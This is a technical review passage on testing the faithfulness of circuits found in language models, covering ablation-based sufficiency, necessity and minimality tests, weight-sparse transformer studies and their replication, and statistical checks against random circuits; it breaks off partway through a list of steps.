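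The greedy sets mixed heads from different classes, and Wang and colleagues could not say what the circuit was missing. One set had five heads: two name-movers, two induction heads and a head that attends to the previous token.

The good results from random subsets are weak evidence that the circuit is complete. A random subset contains half of the circuit's heads on average, or 13. Removing that many may disable the behaviour in both the circuit and the model, which would make the gap between them small even if the circuit were incomplete.

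These milder tests did distinguish the full circuit from the simpler one, which lacks backup and negative heads and had matched the intact model more closely on faithfulness. When the researchers removed random subsets or whole classes, the model often kept working while the simpler circuit failed. Under the greedy search, both circuits had similarly large gaps, so the case for the full circuit depends on subsets that the researchers did not choose for their difficulty.

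Chen and colleagues measure only the effect of ablating the whole circuit, partly because a small sample of subsets can be unreliable. This takes much less compute, but it omits the comparison that exposed the missing A4.

### Minimality

A circuit can also be too large. Ablating each component alone to see whether the score changes is an unreliable test for this, again because of redundancy. If a circuit contains both halves of an OR gate, removing either half leaves the score unchanged, so both would look unnecessary.

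Wang and colleagues therefore allowed a researcher to remove other components first. A circuit is minimal if, for every component v, there is some set K of other components for which

|F(C∖(K∪{v})) − F(C∖K)|

is large. For the OR gate, K is one half and v belongs to the other. Once K is gone, removing v destroys the behaviour, so v counts as necessary.

All 26 heads passed, in the sense that each changed the logit difference by at least 1% of the intact model's value. The sizes varied widely:

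| Head removed | Logit difference before | After | Change as % of 3.56 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate-token head 0.1 | 1.90 | 0.60 | 37 |
| Negative name-mover 10.7 | 3.13 | 4.07 | 26 |
| Name-mover 9.9 | 2.62 | 2.26 | 10 |
| Name-mover 9.6 | 1.91 | 2.11 | 6 |
| Backup name-mover 9.0 | 0.45 | 0.41 | 1 |

Each head is named by its layer number, then its head number. "Before" is the score with the set K removed. For head 9.9, K is empty, so 2.62 should be the score of the whole circuit. The main test gave 3.10, so the two experiments probably used different settings.

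In the row for head 9.6, ablating the head raised the logit difference when the other two name-movers were already ablated. The head still passes because the criterion uses the absolute value of the change. Passing therefore shows only that a head has an effect, which may not be a helpful one.

The criterion is also lenient because it requires only one suitable K, which the researcher is free to search for. Backup head 9.0 passes with a score change of 0.04, measured after the name-movers and negative heads have been removed from the circuit. It is hard to say whether 0.04 is meaningful without knowing how much a head from outside the circuit would change the score under the same conditions.

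### Both tests on sixteen circuits

Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina designed a small model for interpretability research and reported both tests on it in *Sparse Transformer* (October 2026). The model has five layers and was trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. Each MLP has 8,192 neurons, but a gate keeps only the eight most active at each token and sets the rest to zero. This was meant to make each neuron specialise, so that a circuit of neurons would be easy to read. The model's activations are sparse, whereas the weight-sparse models in the next section are missing most of their connections.

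Their main example is the prompt "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", which the model completes with "eat" 98% of the time. The researchers ranked the neurons by their effect on this probability and used a search to add them to the circuit. With 11 neurons, the circuit alone gave "eat" 96% of its original probability. Zeroing those 11 neurons in the full model reduced the probability to 20% of its original value.

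They repeated this for 15 more prompts. With 20 neurons in each circuit, the average sufficiency score over all 16 was 1.01, and 14 circuits reached at least 0.95. Ablating the circuit left a median of 12% of the original probability, and 20% or less in 11 of the 16 cases. The necessity results therefore varied more than the sufficiency results.

Ablated neurons were set to zero rather than to their mean. This matters less than it would in GPT-2 small, because the gate already sets more than 99.9% of the neurons to zero at any token, and the mean of a rarely active neuron is close to zero. The scores are ratios of probabilities, with no correction for what remains when everything is ablated. The attention heads keep running throughout.

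Some circuits became sufficient long before they became necessary, and others did the reverse:

| Predicted word | Neurons needed to keep 95% of the probability | Neurons to ablate to leave 20% or less |
|---|---|---|
| mirror | 3 | More than 50 |
| read | 10 | More than 50 |
| eat | 11 | 11 |
| table | 19 | 4 |
| cry | 15 | 3 |

The results for "mirror" resemble an OR gate. Three neurons are enough to complete "She brushed her hair and looked in the", but ablating them leaves the word with 90% of its original probability. Korznikov and colleagues take this as a sign of redundant pathways. The results for "cry" are closer to an AND gate, since ablating three neurons breaks the prediction but producing it takes 15.

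Measuring the effect by probability exaggerates the redundancy, however. The intact model gives "mirror" a probability of 99.9%, or odds of about 1,000 to 1. Ablating the 20-neuron circuit still leaves a probability of 62%, but the odds are now less than 2 to 1. Probabilities close to 1 hardly change until most of the evidence for a word is gone, whereas a logit difference would have shown the loss much earlier.

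The researchers also found each circuit on a single prompt and scored it on that same prompt. The results show that a few neurons can account for an individual prediction in this model, but not that the 11 neurons for "eat" would be sufficient or necessary in another sentence about a hungry character.

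## A full test on small weight-sparse models, and its replication

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained small language models with most of their connections missing, searched them for circuits, and ran both ablation tests on the circuits they found. They also used one circuit to predict how the whole model would behave on new prompts. A later replication found circuits that passed the sufficiency test but worked differently from the intact model.

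### Models with few connections

In an ordinary, or dense, transformer, nearly every weight is nonzero. Each neuron reads from and writes to every channel (vector entry) of the residual stream. A neuron often takes part in many unrelated computations, so its role in any one of them is hard to describe. Gao and colleagues expected neurons with only a few connections to have narrower roles.

The models resemble GPT-2 but are trained on Python code. After each training step, the training program keeps the largest weights in each matrix and sets the rest to zero. It starts by keeping all the weights and lowers the number over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. Training and running a sparse model takes 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as training and running a dense model of similar ability, so for now the method is practical only for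 small models.

Because the models have so few connections, the team could define circuits in very small units. A node is one neuron, one channel of an attention head's queries, keys or values, or one channel of the residual stream at the point where a block reads from it or writes to it. An edge is a single nonzero weight. The simplest MLP circuit, in which one neuron reads from one channel and writes to one channel, has three nodes and two edges. By comparison, a node in the IOI circuit is a whole attention head with nearly 200,000 weights.

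The team wrote 20 tasks, each a choice between two ways to continue a piece of code. Four of them give an idea of the range:

| Task | What the model has to decide |
|---|---|
| Quotes | Whether a string ends with a single or a double quote |
| Bracket counting | Whether to close one list or two |
| Variable type | Whether ".add" or "+=" follows a variable, which depends on whether it holds a set or a string |
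| Loops | Whether "in" or a colon comes next, which depends on whether the loop is a "for" or a "while" loop |

### Pruning to a target loss

For each task, Gao and colleagues pruned the model to find the smallest circuit that could still do the task. They gave each node a switch, whereas Hanna and colleagues gave one to each edge. A node that is switched off passes on its mean activation over the pretraining data instead of its current activation. Each switch has the same setting at every token of every prompt.

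The program learns the switches. Behind each one is an adjustable number between −1 and 1, and the switch is on when that number is above zero. A switch that jumps from off to on gives gradient descent no slope to follow, so the program uses the slope of a smooth S-shaped curve as a stand-in. It then minimises

task cross-entropy + λk

where k is the number of nodes switched on and λ is the cost of each node. Afterwards the program searches for the value of k at which the circuit's loss reaches the target, normally 0.15. A loss of 0.15 corresponds to a typical probability of e^(−0.15), or 86%, for the right completion. The team also tuned the settings of the search separately for each model and task, using 256 pruning runs each time.

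The pruned circuits were often overconfident or underconfident, so the team fitted one more correction that multiplies the final logits by a constant and shifts them. Suppose a circuit gives the right completion a logit 1 higher than the wrong one. Counting only these two completions, the right one has a probability of 73%, for a loss of 0.31. Doubling the logits raises the probability to 88% and lowers the loss to 0.13, even though the circuit does no new computation. Gao and colleagues say it is unclear whether this correction is justified in general.

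The means are computed over general code, so the ablated nodes carry no information that a closing quote is due. The circuit still gets some help from a table that the mask doesn't cover, which adjusts the logits based only on the most recent token. When both versions of a prompt end in the same token, the table can make both completions more likely but can't help the circuit distinguish between them.

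### What the pruning rewards

The team started its search for settings at λ = 0.0001. At that value, switching a node on is worthwhile only if it lowers the task loss by more than 0.0001. Only the task loss counts in a node's favour, because the formula doesn't include the intact model's predictions or internal activations.

If the intact model gets a prompt wrong, a circuit that gets it right has a lower loss than one that repeats the mistake, even though it describes the model less well. The search is also likely to remove a node that pushes against the right answer, as the negative name-movers do in GPT-2 small, since removing it both lowers the loss and makes the circuit smaller. And the search can keep a node for something it does only when most of the network is ablated.

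Every circuit reaches a loss of 0.15 because the program stops there, so the sufficiency result is not a discovery in the way that the IOI circuit's 87% was. The informative results are the circuit's size, the effect of ablating it, and whether it predicts anything about the intact model on prompts that the search did not use.

Gao and colleagues compared a sparse and a dense model with about the same pretraining loss. At any given task loss, the sparse model's circuits were roughly 16 times smaller on average, measured in edges. Counting edges somewhat favours sparse models. If ten neurons read from ten channels in a dense model, there are 100 edges between them, because every weight is nonzero. The same twenty nodes in a sparse model might have only a handful. The factor of 16 therefore reflects both a simpler mechanism and the lower number of connections that the training method guarantees.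 The replication counted nodes, which helps to separate the two.

For the necessity test, the team ablated only the circuit's nodes. The task loss increased greatly, and slightly more for larger circuits than for smaller ones. This suggests that the rest of the network could not fully compensate, unlike in GPT-2 small, where ablating all three name-movers reduced the logit difference by only 5%.

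### The circuit that closes strings

The clearest example is the circuit for quotes, which has 12 nodes and 9 edges. It works in two steps:

1. In the first MLP, one neuron detects an opening quote of either kind. Another neuron is positive at a double quote and negative at a single quote.
2. A later attention head uses the first signal as its key and the second as its value. At the last token the head's query is a positive constant, so it attends wherever the key is high, which is at the opening quote. It copies the positive or negative value from there to the last position, where the sign determines which closing quote the model predicts.

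Gao and colleagues tested parts of this account separately. To check that the query is constant, they fixed it at one value across the pretraining data, which raised the model's loss by 0.000026 per token, compared with 0.000147 when they set it to zero. A constant query therefore provides about 82% of the query's benefit on ordinary code, and the rest must come from variation with the text. They also examined when the circuit's nodes are active outside the task. One node was positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted ones and close to zero elsewhere, but they chose this example for its clarity, and other nodes were less consistent.

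Finding this circuit took some manual work. The team picked three tasks because their circuits looked simple and spent about a day on each, including time removing nodes that the pruning had kept even though they hardly affected the loss.

OpenAI's summary for general readers, *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), goes further and describes the exact connections as both sufficient and necessary. The paper, however, ablated nodes rather than individual edges. The two neurons and the head's two channels have 41 edges to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses 9 of them. Ablating those nodes cuts all 41 edges, so the result shows that the nodes are necessary, but not that those 9 edges in particular are.

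The circuit for variable types is harder to explain. Suppose a program creates a variable called "current" as an empty set and uses it many lines later. Gao and colleagues believe that one attention head copies the name "current" onto the token that creates the set, and that when the name appears again, a second head attends to that token and copies the type from it. OpenAI describes its explanations of such circuits as partial.

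### A prediction about the intact model

The bracket-counting circuit led to a stronger kind of test. In this task the model has to close a flat list with one bracket and a nested list with two. The circuit works in three steps:

1. The embedding of an open bracket writes to a few residual channels, which act as bracket detectors.
2. A head in layer 2 attends about equally to every token, so it averages the detector signal over the text so far. It writes the average to one residual channel as a measure of nesting depth.
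3. A head in layer 4 compares this measure with a threshold and signals "close two lists" only if the measure is high enough.

If the detector has a value of 1 at each open bracket and 0 elsewhere, the measure of depth is

d = (number of open brackets) / n

where n is the number of tokens. This is a poor way to measure depth, because it also depends on length. Two open brackets among 10 tokens give 0.2, and one open bracket among 10 tokens gives 0.1, so a threshold of 0.15 separates the nested list from the flat one. But two open brackets among 40 tokens give only 0.05. If the circuit is right, the model should mistake a long nested list for a flat one.

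Gao and colleagues tried this on the unpruned model, and the model failed to close the second bracket on long lists. The failures varied with the strength of the channel the circuit uses for depth. The formula also predicts the opposite mistake, since extra open brackets earlier in the text should raise the average. When the researchers put unmatched brackets in a code comment before a flat list, the model closed two lists instead of one.

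This is better evidence than either ablation score because the pruning used only the task's own prompts and never rewarded a circuit for sharing the model's mistakes. A circuit that solved the task by another method would probably have predicted different errors.

The long lists also caused errors in dense models of similar ability. Gao and colleagues take this as a sign that the weakness is not limited to sparse models. But it also means that a model can fail this way without these particular nodes, so the failure alone supports the general idea of averaging more than it does the exact circuit. The match with one channel's activation is more specific evidence for the circuit.

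The published description is also simpler than the circuit that pruning found. The researchers left out 11 attention channels and 48 MLP neurons, and multiplied two of the remaining activations by constants to compensate for removed components. For example, attention layers 2 and 3 both write to the channel for depth, so they ablated layer 3's contribution and scaled up layer 2's. To check this, they replaced layer 3's contribution in the full model with a linear function of layer 2's. The loss rose by 0.0007 per token, compared with 0.004 when they set layer 3's contribution to zero, so most of that contribution was redundant. They warn that using rescaling freely could hide nodes that serve several functions at once.

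The team also made a first attempt to connect these circuits to dense models. They trained a sparse model together with "bridges", maps that translate its activations into those of a dense model and back. They then changed the sparse model's signal for quote type and translated the change into the dense model's activations. The dense model, prompted with a double-quoted string, became much more likely to predict a single quote. The effect was weaker on a second task. These experiments show that the translated signal influences the dense model, but they don't test whether the dense model has the same circuit.

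### A replication on children's stories

Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, repeated the work on English text during a fellowship at Anthropic. The sparse models had two layers and between 0.5 and 1.3 million nonzero weights, and a dense model with 1.4 million served for comparison. All of them learned from SimpleStories, a collection of simple children's stories. There were three tasks:

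- pronouns: continue "when leo ran to the beach," with "he", or the same kind of sentence about Mia with "she"
- a simplified form of IOI: continue "when leo went to the shop, mia urged" with "him", the pronoun for the first person
- questions: choose between a question mark and a full stop at the end of a short sentence

Drori followed Gao and colleagues' pruning method closely, but found that setting ablated nodes to zero usually gave much smaller circuits than setting them to their mean. Drori therefore used zero for the rest of the project.

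The main result mostly held. On the pronoun and IOI tasks, all three sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense model at the same loss. On the questions task, only two of the three did, and by a smaller margin. Drori counted nodes instead of edges, so the advantage of sparse models does not come only from having fewer connections. The circuits also looked easy to interpret. But the comparison is rough because the models differed in their number of nonzero weights.

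#### A nonsense task

Drori then changed the correct answers in the pronoun task to "is" after a male name and "when" after a female name, as in "when rita went to the woods, when". Pruning produced a circuit with about 30 nodes and a loss below 0.05, which means the circuit typically gave the nonsensical answer a probability above 95%. The ordinary pronoun task took about 10 nodes at a similar loss.

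Drori notes that the difference in size is somewhat reassuring, since the real behaviour was easier to find than the invented one. But 30 nodes is still a small circuit, and if the task had been less obviously absurd, one could not have told from the loss that the model doesn't do it. The network does contain information about the gender of the name, and the search apparently found nodes that connect this information to two arbitrary words once everything else is ablated.

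Comparing this circuit's output with the intact model's would show that the two don't match. Suppose the intact model gives the nonsense word almost no probability, and the circuit gives it 95%. The circuit can then give at most 5% to all other words combined, so the KL divergence from the model to the circuit is at least log(1/0.05), or about 3. The nonsense result is therefore a strong argument against using task loss alone as the score, but a weaker one against ablation tests that measure how closely the circuit matches the model.

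#### A missing attention pattern

The other problems are harder to detect from outputs. In the pronoun task, one head in the intact model attends strongly from the last word to the name. Drori's circuit for the task includes this head's values but none of its queries or keys. With the queries and keys set to zero, every position gets the same score, so the head spreads its attention evenly over the sentence.

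The circuit still works because the value nodes kept by pruning are strongly active on names and almost inactive on other words, so an even average over the sentence contains little except the name. The circuit gives the right pronoun but leaves out a crucial part of the computation, which is how the model finds the name.

Switching to mean-ablation would not necessarily solve this, because if every key is fixed at the same mean, every position still gets the same score and the attention is still uniform. A different replacement value might change which nodes the search selects, but a head without its queries and keys would lose its pattern either way.

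#### Nodes that change their role

Pruning fixes most of a node's inputs, so the node may start to respond to something else. Drori compared the same nodes before and after pruning and found several that responded to different things:

| Node in the circuit for | After pruning | In the intact model |
|---|---|---|
| IOI, layer 0 | Negative on female names | Positive on male names |
| IOI, layer 1 | At the last word, signals the gender of the first name | At the last word, does not depend on the first name |
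| Questions, layer 1 | Signals whether the sentence is a question | Does not signal this at the end of the sentence |

Someone who labelled these nodes from their behaviour in the pruned model would describe a mechanism that the intact model doesn't have. The labels might still be clear and fit the circuit perfectly, which is why Drori calls such circuits interpretable yet unfaithful. A simple precaution is to plot each node's activations in both models before labelling it, as in these comparisons.

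#### Failure on slightly different prompts

In the simplified IOI task, the two people in the training prompts always had different genders, so using the pronoun for the first person gives the same answer as using the opposite of the pronoun for the second person. These two rules give different answers only when both people have the same gender.

| Prompt | First rule | Second rule |
|---|---|---|
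| when leo went to the shop, mia urged | him | him |
| when rita went to the shop, mia urged | her | him |

The first rule is correct. Drori tested a sparse model whose average probability for the right pronoun, out of "him" and "her" only, was 0.89 when the genders differed and 0.81 when they were the same. The second rule alone would have given the right pronoun a probability close to 0 on the same-gender prompts, so the model must rely mainly on the first.

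Drori then pruned this model 100 times from different random starting points, using only prompts with different genders. In 77 runs the circuit reached a loss below 0.15. On same-gender prompts, many of these 77 circuits gave the right pronoun a probability close to 0, so they had picked up only the second rule.

The model may use both rules to some extent. If the second rule had a small influence, we would expect the model to score lower on same-gender prompts, as it does. In that case, these circuits would contain a real but minor part of the model's mechanism, mistaken for the whole. They would still wrongly predict what the model does on prompts only slightly different from those used in the search.

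The choice of prompts contributed to this failure. The two rules agree on prompts with different genders, so neither task loss nor KL divergence could have reliably distinguished them. A researcher could have found the problem by testing a few same-gender prompts. Gao and colleagues ran the same kind of check on the bracket-counting circuit, which passed. They used the circuit to predict how the model would handle unusual inputs, then gave those inputs to the intact model.

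### How normalisation helps a small circuit

Drori's explanation for some of the very small circuits involves the final normalisation layer, which also softened the effect of removing a single head in the necessity tests. In a sufficiency test, the researcher ablates nearly everything, so the layer's divisor can shrink much further.

Suppose that in the intact model 40 nodes each add 0.1 in the direction that favours the right answer, for a total of 4. The rest of the vector, at right angles to this direction, has a length of 20. A circuit keeps 5 of the 40 nodes, and ablation reduces the rest of the vector to a length of 2. Dividing by the vector's length gives:

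| | Signal for the right answer | Length of the vector | Signal after dividing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 4.0 | 20.4 | 0.20 |
| Circuit | 0.5 | 2.06 | 0.24 |
| Circuit, with the intact model's divisor | 0.5 | 20.4 | 0.02 |

The circuit supplies one eighth of the original signal, yet after normalisation it favours the right answer more strongly than the intact model does. This could also explain how a head with uniform attention can work well enough. In a seven-token sentence, uniform attention passes on only a seventh of the signal from the name, but normalisation can compensate by dividing by a smaller number.

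A researcher can prevent this by freezing normalisation. They run the intact model on the same prompts, store the number each normalisation layer divides by, and use the stored numbers in the pruned model. The last row of the table shows the result for the example. When Drori froze normalisation, the circuits needed to reach a given loss became much larger, as expected if the explanation is right.

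But freezing did not reliably make the circuits more faithful. The IOI circuits did better on same-gender prompts than before in the larger of two sparse models, but worse in the smaller one, which surprised Drori. One possible cause is that all 100 runs for a model shared one set of search settings, which may have suited one model better than the other. Drori still considers freezing right in principle, but it evidently doesn't remove the other ways a circuit can differ from the model.

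The correction that Gao and colleagues fit to the final logits raises a related problem, because multiplying the logits by a constant has much the same effect as reducing the divisor in the final normalisation. If a researcher freezes the normalisation but keeps this correction, the correction can still enlarge a weak signal.

### How far the criticism goes

Drori's criticism applies to the pruning method and doesn't show that sparse training is a bad idea. The models might contain simple, faithful circuits that this search fails to find. Drori suggests settling on a good measure of faithfulness, changing the search to optimise it, and only then asking again whether sparse models have smaller circuits.

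The detailed examples of failure also come from circuits that Drori found with zero-ablation, whereas Gao and colleagues used mean-ablation. Drori chose zero-ablation because it made the circuits smaller, but later thought that mean-ablation might have given more faithful ones. With mean-ablation, the circuit for a task as simple as matching a pronoun to a name would have had about 100 nodes instead of about 10. No one has yet shown that these larger circuits would avoid the problems.

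It is also unclear how general the advantage of zero-ablation is. One commenter on the post was surprised by it and wrote that their own group's experiments had generally found the opposite. Normalisation may partly explain the advantage in Drori's models. Zero-ablation removes the nodes' constant parts, so the vector can shrink further than it would under mean-ablation, and the final layer then enlarges the circuit's signal more. Another commenter suspected that a search can choose ablations whose errors cancel, which is a different weakness that stricter tests address.

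Drori's models and tasks also differ from the originals, so the results don't refute the circuits for quotes and brackets. Those circuits have support that Drori's examples lack, because the team examined the nodes by hand and, for brackets, made a successful prediction about the unpruned model. But the team studied circuits this closely for only three of the 20 tasks. For the other 17, the evidence is mainly that the circuit reaches a target loss, which the search was designed to achieve, and that ablating the circuit does damage.

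Drori also tried a measure that is close to a necessity test. It ranks all the model's nodes by how much ablating each one alone raises the task loss, then counts how many of the top 20 are in the circuit. Every circuit Drori examined scored badly. But the important nodes missing from the circuits often had activations that were hard to interpret, whether the ablation used zero or the mean. Drori suspects that these nodes mostly keep activations within their normal range, as a constant bias would. If so, a low score doesn't show that the circuit is missing part of the computation that solves the task.

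### A later test of single weights

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (July 2026), Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim studied both sets of models without pruning. They asked whether a short rule can describe when a single weight matters. They set one weight to zero in an otherwise intact model and recorded where in the text the model's predictions changed most. A separate language model then proposed rules to describe those places, such as "the token is 'import' or 'from'".

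To test a rule, they kept the weight at zero everywhere except where the rule applied. If CE₀ is the intact model's loss, CE∅ the loss with the weight ablated everywhere, and CE_f the loss with the weight restored where rule f applies, then

recovery = 1 − (CE_f − CE₀) / (CE∅ − CE₀)

They also calculated recovery with the weight restored only where the rule did not apply, and called this the inverse. A good rule has a recovery near 1 and an inverse near 0. For example, suppose the loss is 2.000 in the intact model, 2.010 without the weight, 2.002 with the weight restored where the rule applies, and 2.009 with it restored everywhere else. Then the recovery is 0.8 and the inverse is 0.1. A rule passed if its recovery was at least 0.75, its inverse was at most 0.25, and it applied to no more than half of the text.

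The main results count only weights whose rules passed reliably on ten new samples of text:

| Model | Nonzero weights with a reliable rule |
|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, sparse | 15.0% |
| Drori, sparse | 9.6% |
| Drori, dense | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, dense | 0.4% |

The sparse models did better than the dense ones whichever of four language models generated the rules, although the percentages varied considerably. In the sparse models, about a quarter of the weights with the largest effect on the loss had a reliable rule. These figures may be too low, because rules about a few neighbouring tokens can't express everything a weight might respond to.

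The result supports sparse training but doesn't answer Drori's criticism of the pruning. Because the rest of the model was running normally, a weight could not take on a new role the way the nodes in Drori's circuits did. But a rule of this kind describes only when a weight matters. A circuit has to explain what the weight computes and which other weights it works with.

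## Checking that the circuit beats chance

A researcher usually picks a circuit from a huge number of candidates. For example, there are about 3 × 10^28 ways to choose 26 of GPT-2 small's 144 heads. A search over that many subgraphs may find one that does the task even if the intact model does it another way, or doesn't do it at all, as with Drori's nonsense answers. To judge a circuit's score, we need to know what score to expect from circuits that the model doesn't use.

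### Subnetworks that work without training

The clearest evidence that selection alone can produce a behaviour comes from image classifiers. In *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets*, Zhou, Lan and colleagues (2019) left a network's random weights untrained and instead trained a mask that either keeps each weight unchanged or sets it to zero. Each weight has an adjustable number that determines its probability of being kept, and gradient descent changes only these numbers.

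On handwritten digits, an untrained network is right about 10% of the time, the same as guessing, and a random mask doesn't help. With a learned mask, untrained networks were right 95.3% of the time on the digits and 65.4% on small colour photographs. The best variants, which also gave all the weights in a layer the same size and rescaled the ones that remained, reached 98.0% and 76.5%. Training the weights normally gave 97.7% and 78.3%. Zhou and colleagues concluded that masking is itself a kind of training.

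Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues (2019), in *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?*, extended the result to ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs. In a random network of a type called Wide ResNet-50, they found a subnetwork that matched a trained ResNet-34 and had fewer weights. Their explanation is a counting argument. If a given subnetwork performs well with probability q, and there are S subnetworks, the probability that none of them performs well is roughly

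(1 − q)^S

Suppose q, the probability that a given subnetwork works, is one in a billion. A set of 34 weights has more than ten billion subsets, and if S is ten billion, the probability that none works is about 0.005%. The formula treats subnetworks as independent even though they share weights, so it provides intuition rather than a proof.

These results show that a subnetwork can do a task that the full network can't, but not that circuits in trained language models are products of the search. A mask on the digit network involves 266,000 choices, one for each weight, whereas a circuit of heads in GPT-2 small involves 144. Fewer choices leave a search less room to build a behaviour, though circuits of neurons are closer to the masks in this way. Zhou and colleagues' learned masks also kept between 11% and 93% of the weights, and many circuits are much smaller. A trained language model also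 already performs the task, so a search could find the mechanism that the model itself uses.

### Four controls

A researcher can check a circuit against chance in several ways:

- **Random circuits.** Draw many circuits with the same number of units, of the same types and in the same layers. Run both ablation tests on each and report how many the proposed circuit beats.
- **Other seeds.** Repeat the search with different random seeds and different samples of prompts, then measure the overlap. The usual measure is the Jaccard index, the number of units in both circuits divided by the number in either.
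- **Held-out prompts.** Fix the circuit, then score it on new prompts from the same templates and on types of prompt that the search never used.
- **Unrelated tasks.** Ablate the circuit and measure performance on other tasks. If they suffer as much as the original task, the circuit is not specific to it.

*Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* applies the first three to Pythia-410M, which has 384 heads. The model reads 200 symbols, a mixture of Bs and Cs, and then chooses between the words "various" and "successful", neither of which is correct. The researchers measured how much the logit difference between the words changes when the number of Bs rises from 50 to 150, and searched for up to 12 heads that cause this "count effect". They ablated each head by setting its output to zero at the last position.

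| Order of the symbols | Heads chosen | Effect removed by chosen heads | By random heads in the same layers | By chosen heads, new counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bs first | 1 | 90.6% | 2.0% | 83.2% |
| Cs first | 12 | 65.5% | 4.3% | 61.2% |
| Alternating | 3 | 91.6% | 6.1% | 83.9% |
| Random | About 7 | 86.6% | 6.9% | 78.6% |

The chosen heads did far better than random ones, and nearly as well on new counts as on the original ones. For the random order, the researchers compared the heads found with three seeds. The two least similar sets contained nine distinct heads between them and shared five. Two random sets of seven heads would share about 0.1 heads on average.

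As a harder test, the researchers chose eight heads using symbol prompts with "yes" and "no" as the answers, then ablated them on a different type of prompt. These prompts gave the model 16 short reports in English about, for example, whether an item is open or closed, and asked which state had more support. Ablating the eight heads lowered accuracy by 8.2 percentage points, compared with 0.8 for random heads and 15.2 for heads chosen on the English prompts. The heads evidently matter for both types of prompt, but they may only help the model write "yes" or "no" rather than weigh the reports.

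### Five hypothesis tests

*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) turned comparisons like these into statistical tests and applied them to six published circuits. Two belong to Tracr models, whose true circuits are known. The others are the IOI circuit, the docstring circuit, an induction circuit in a two-layer attention-only model, and a "greater-than" circuit in GPT-2 small. The greater-than task is to complete sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year.

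All these circuits consist of edges. The researchers replaced ablated edges with values from an altered prompt for the GPT-2 small tasks and the docstring task, and with zero for induction, so none of these results comes from mean-ablation.

Each test rejects its null hypothesis if the data would be unlikely under it, with a threshold of 5%. In the three strictest tests, the null hypothesis describes an ideal circuit, so a circuit passes if the test does not reject that hypothesis. Below, s is the task score on a prompt, such as the logit difference.

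**Equivalence.** The null hypothesis is that the circuit C and the model M are about equally likely to beat each other:

|P(s(C(x)) > s(M(x))) − 1/2| < 0.1

The statistic is the distance between one half and the share of prompts on which the circuit wins. The IOI circuit won on 24% of prompts, docstring on 10%, greater-than on 7% and induction on 3%, so all four failed. The Tracr circuits gave exactly the same output as their models.

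The test counts the prompts on which the circuit beats the model and ignores the margin. A circuit that always scores 0.01 below the model would fail, while one that scores 2 above it on half the prompts and 2 below it on the rest would pass. The result also depends on the ablation settings. For example, when Miller and colleagues mean-ablated edges, the IOI circuit beat the model on most prompts.

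**Independence.** If the circuit performs the whole task, the model's score without it, s(M∖C(x)), should be independent of the full model's score, s(M(x)), across prompts. This is the null hypothesis. The test statistic is the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion, which measures both linear and non-linear dependence. To see how large it gets by chance, the researchers repeatedly shuffled the full model's scores among the prompts and recalculated it.

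Of the four circuits, only the induction circuit passed (p = 0.67). The p-value was 0.01 for both IOI and docstring, and lower for greater-than. But the induction data had only 40 text sequences, and Shi and colleagues did not measure how often the test misses a real dependence. Passing also doesn't guarantee that ablation removed the behaviour. For example, if the ablated model had a logit difference of exactly 3 on every prompt, its score would be independent of the full model's.

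**Minimality.** Wang and colleagues' minimality test had no baseline for how much removing an irrelevant component changes the score. Shi and colleagues supply one. For each edge e in the circuit they calculate

δ(e) = the average of |s(C(x)) − s(C∖e(x))|

They then add a random path to the circuit, remove one of its new edges, and measure the change in the same way. Repeating this 1,000 to 10,000 times shows how much removing an edge that presumably does nothing changes the score. The null hypothesis is that e has a larger effect than over 90% of these random edges. If the test rejects this for any edge, after correcting for the number of edges tested, the circuit is not minimal.

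The Tracr and induction circuits passed, while the IOI and greater-than circuits failed. The paper's results for the docstring circuit conflict. It is listed as minimal in the main results, but in an appendix fewer than half of its edges stood out from random ones. Because the test removes edges one at a time, it can count an edge as unnecessary when another edge does the same job. Shi and colleagues also removed edges cumulatively, starting with the least important. They could remove about half of the greater-than circuit's edges without making it less faithful, and about 20% of the IOI circuit's edges with little effect.

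**Sufficiency.** This test and the next compare the proposed circuit with random ones, and the circuit passes if the test rejects the null hypothesis that it isn't special. For sufficiency, the null hypothesis is that the circuit has less than a 90% chance of matching the model more closely than a random circuit does. The researchers built each random circuit by adding random paths between input and output until it reached a chosen size. The test statistic is the share of 100 random circuits that the proposed circuit beats. By the binomial formula, the circuit has to beat at least 96 to pass.

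The null hypothesis of the **partial necessity** test is that ablating the circuit has at most a 90% chance of doing more damage than ablating a random circuit of the same size. The researchers drew the random circuits from either the circuit's complement or the whole model.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality | Size of random circuits beaten on sufficiency | Partial necessity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
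| Both Tracr circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass | Not given | Not given |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass | 30% of the model | Pass |
| Docstring | Fail | Fail | Unclear | 30% of the model | Pass against the complement only |
| IOI | Fail | Fail | Fail | 90% of the model | Pass |
| Greater-than | Fail | Fail | Fail | 90% of the model | Pass |

Shi and colleagues conclude that the published circuits fall short of the ideal but are far from random subnetworks. The necessity test is harder to interpret for IOI and greater-than, where ablating the entire model changed its output less than ablating only the circuit did. This happened when the ablation used values from an altered prompt, but not when it used zeros. Shi and colleagues warn that damage from ablation is not enough to judge a circuit.

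### Why a random circuit is a weak opponent

A proposed circuit can beat random circuits that contain 90% of the model's edges and still include many edges that the task doesn't need. Suppose the task needs 50 particular edges and a random circuit includes each one independently with probability 0.9. The random circuit contains all 50 with probability 0.9^50, or about 0.5%, so almost every random circuit lacks at least one of them.

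A random circuit also hasn't been selected by a search. If a search scores 10,000 circuits whose results are all luck and keeps the best one, that circuit will beat about 99.99% of random circuits on the same prompts. Testing on new prompts would detect this kind of luck, but it would not rule out a subgraph that can do the task but that the model doesn't use. Zhou and colleagues measured their accuracies on new images, and the masked networks still did well.

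A fairer comparison gives the null the same search. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* does this as follows:

1. Match each prompt that has 150 Bs with one that has 50.
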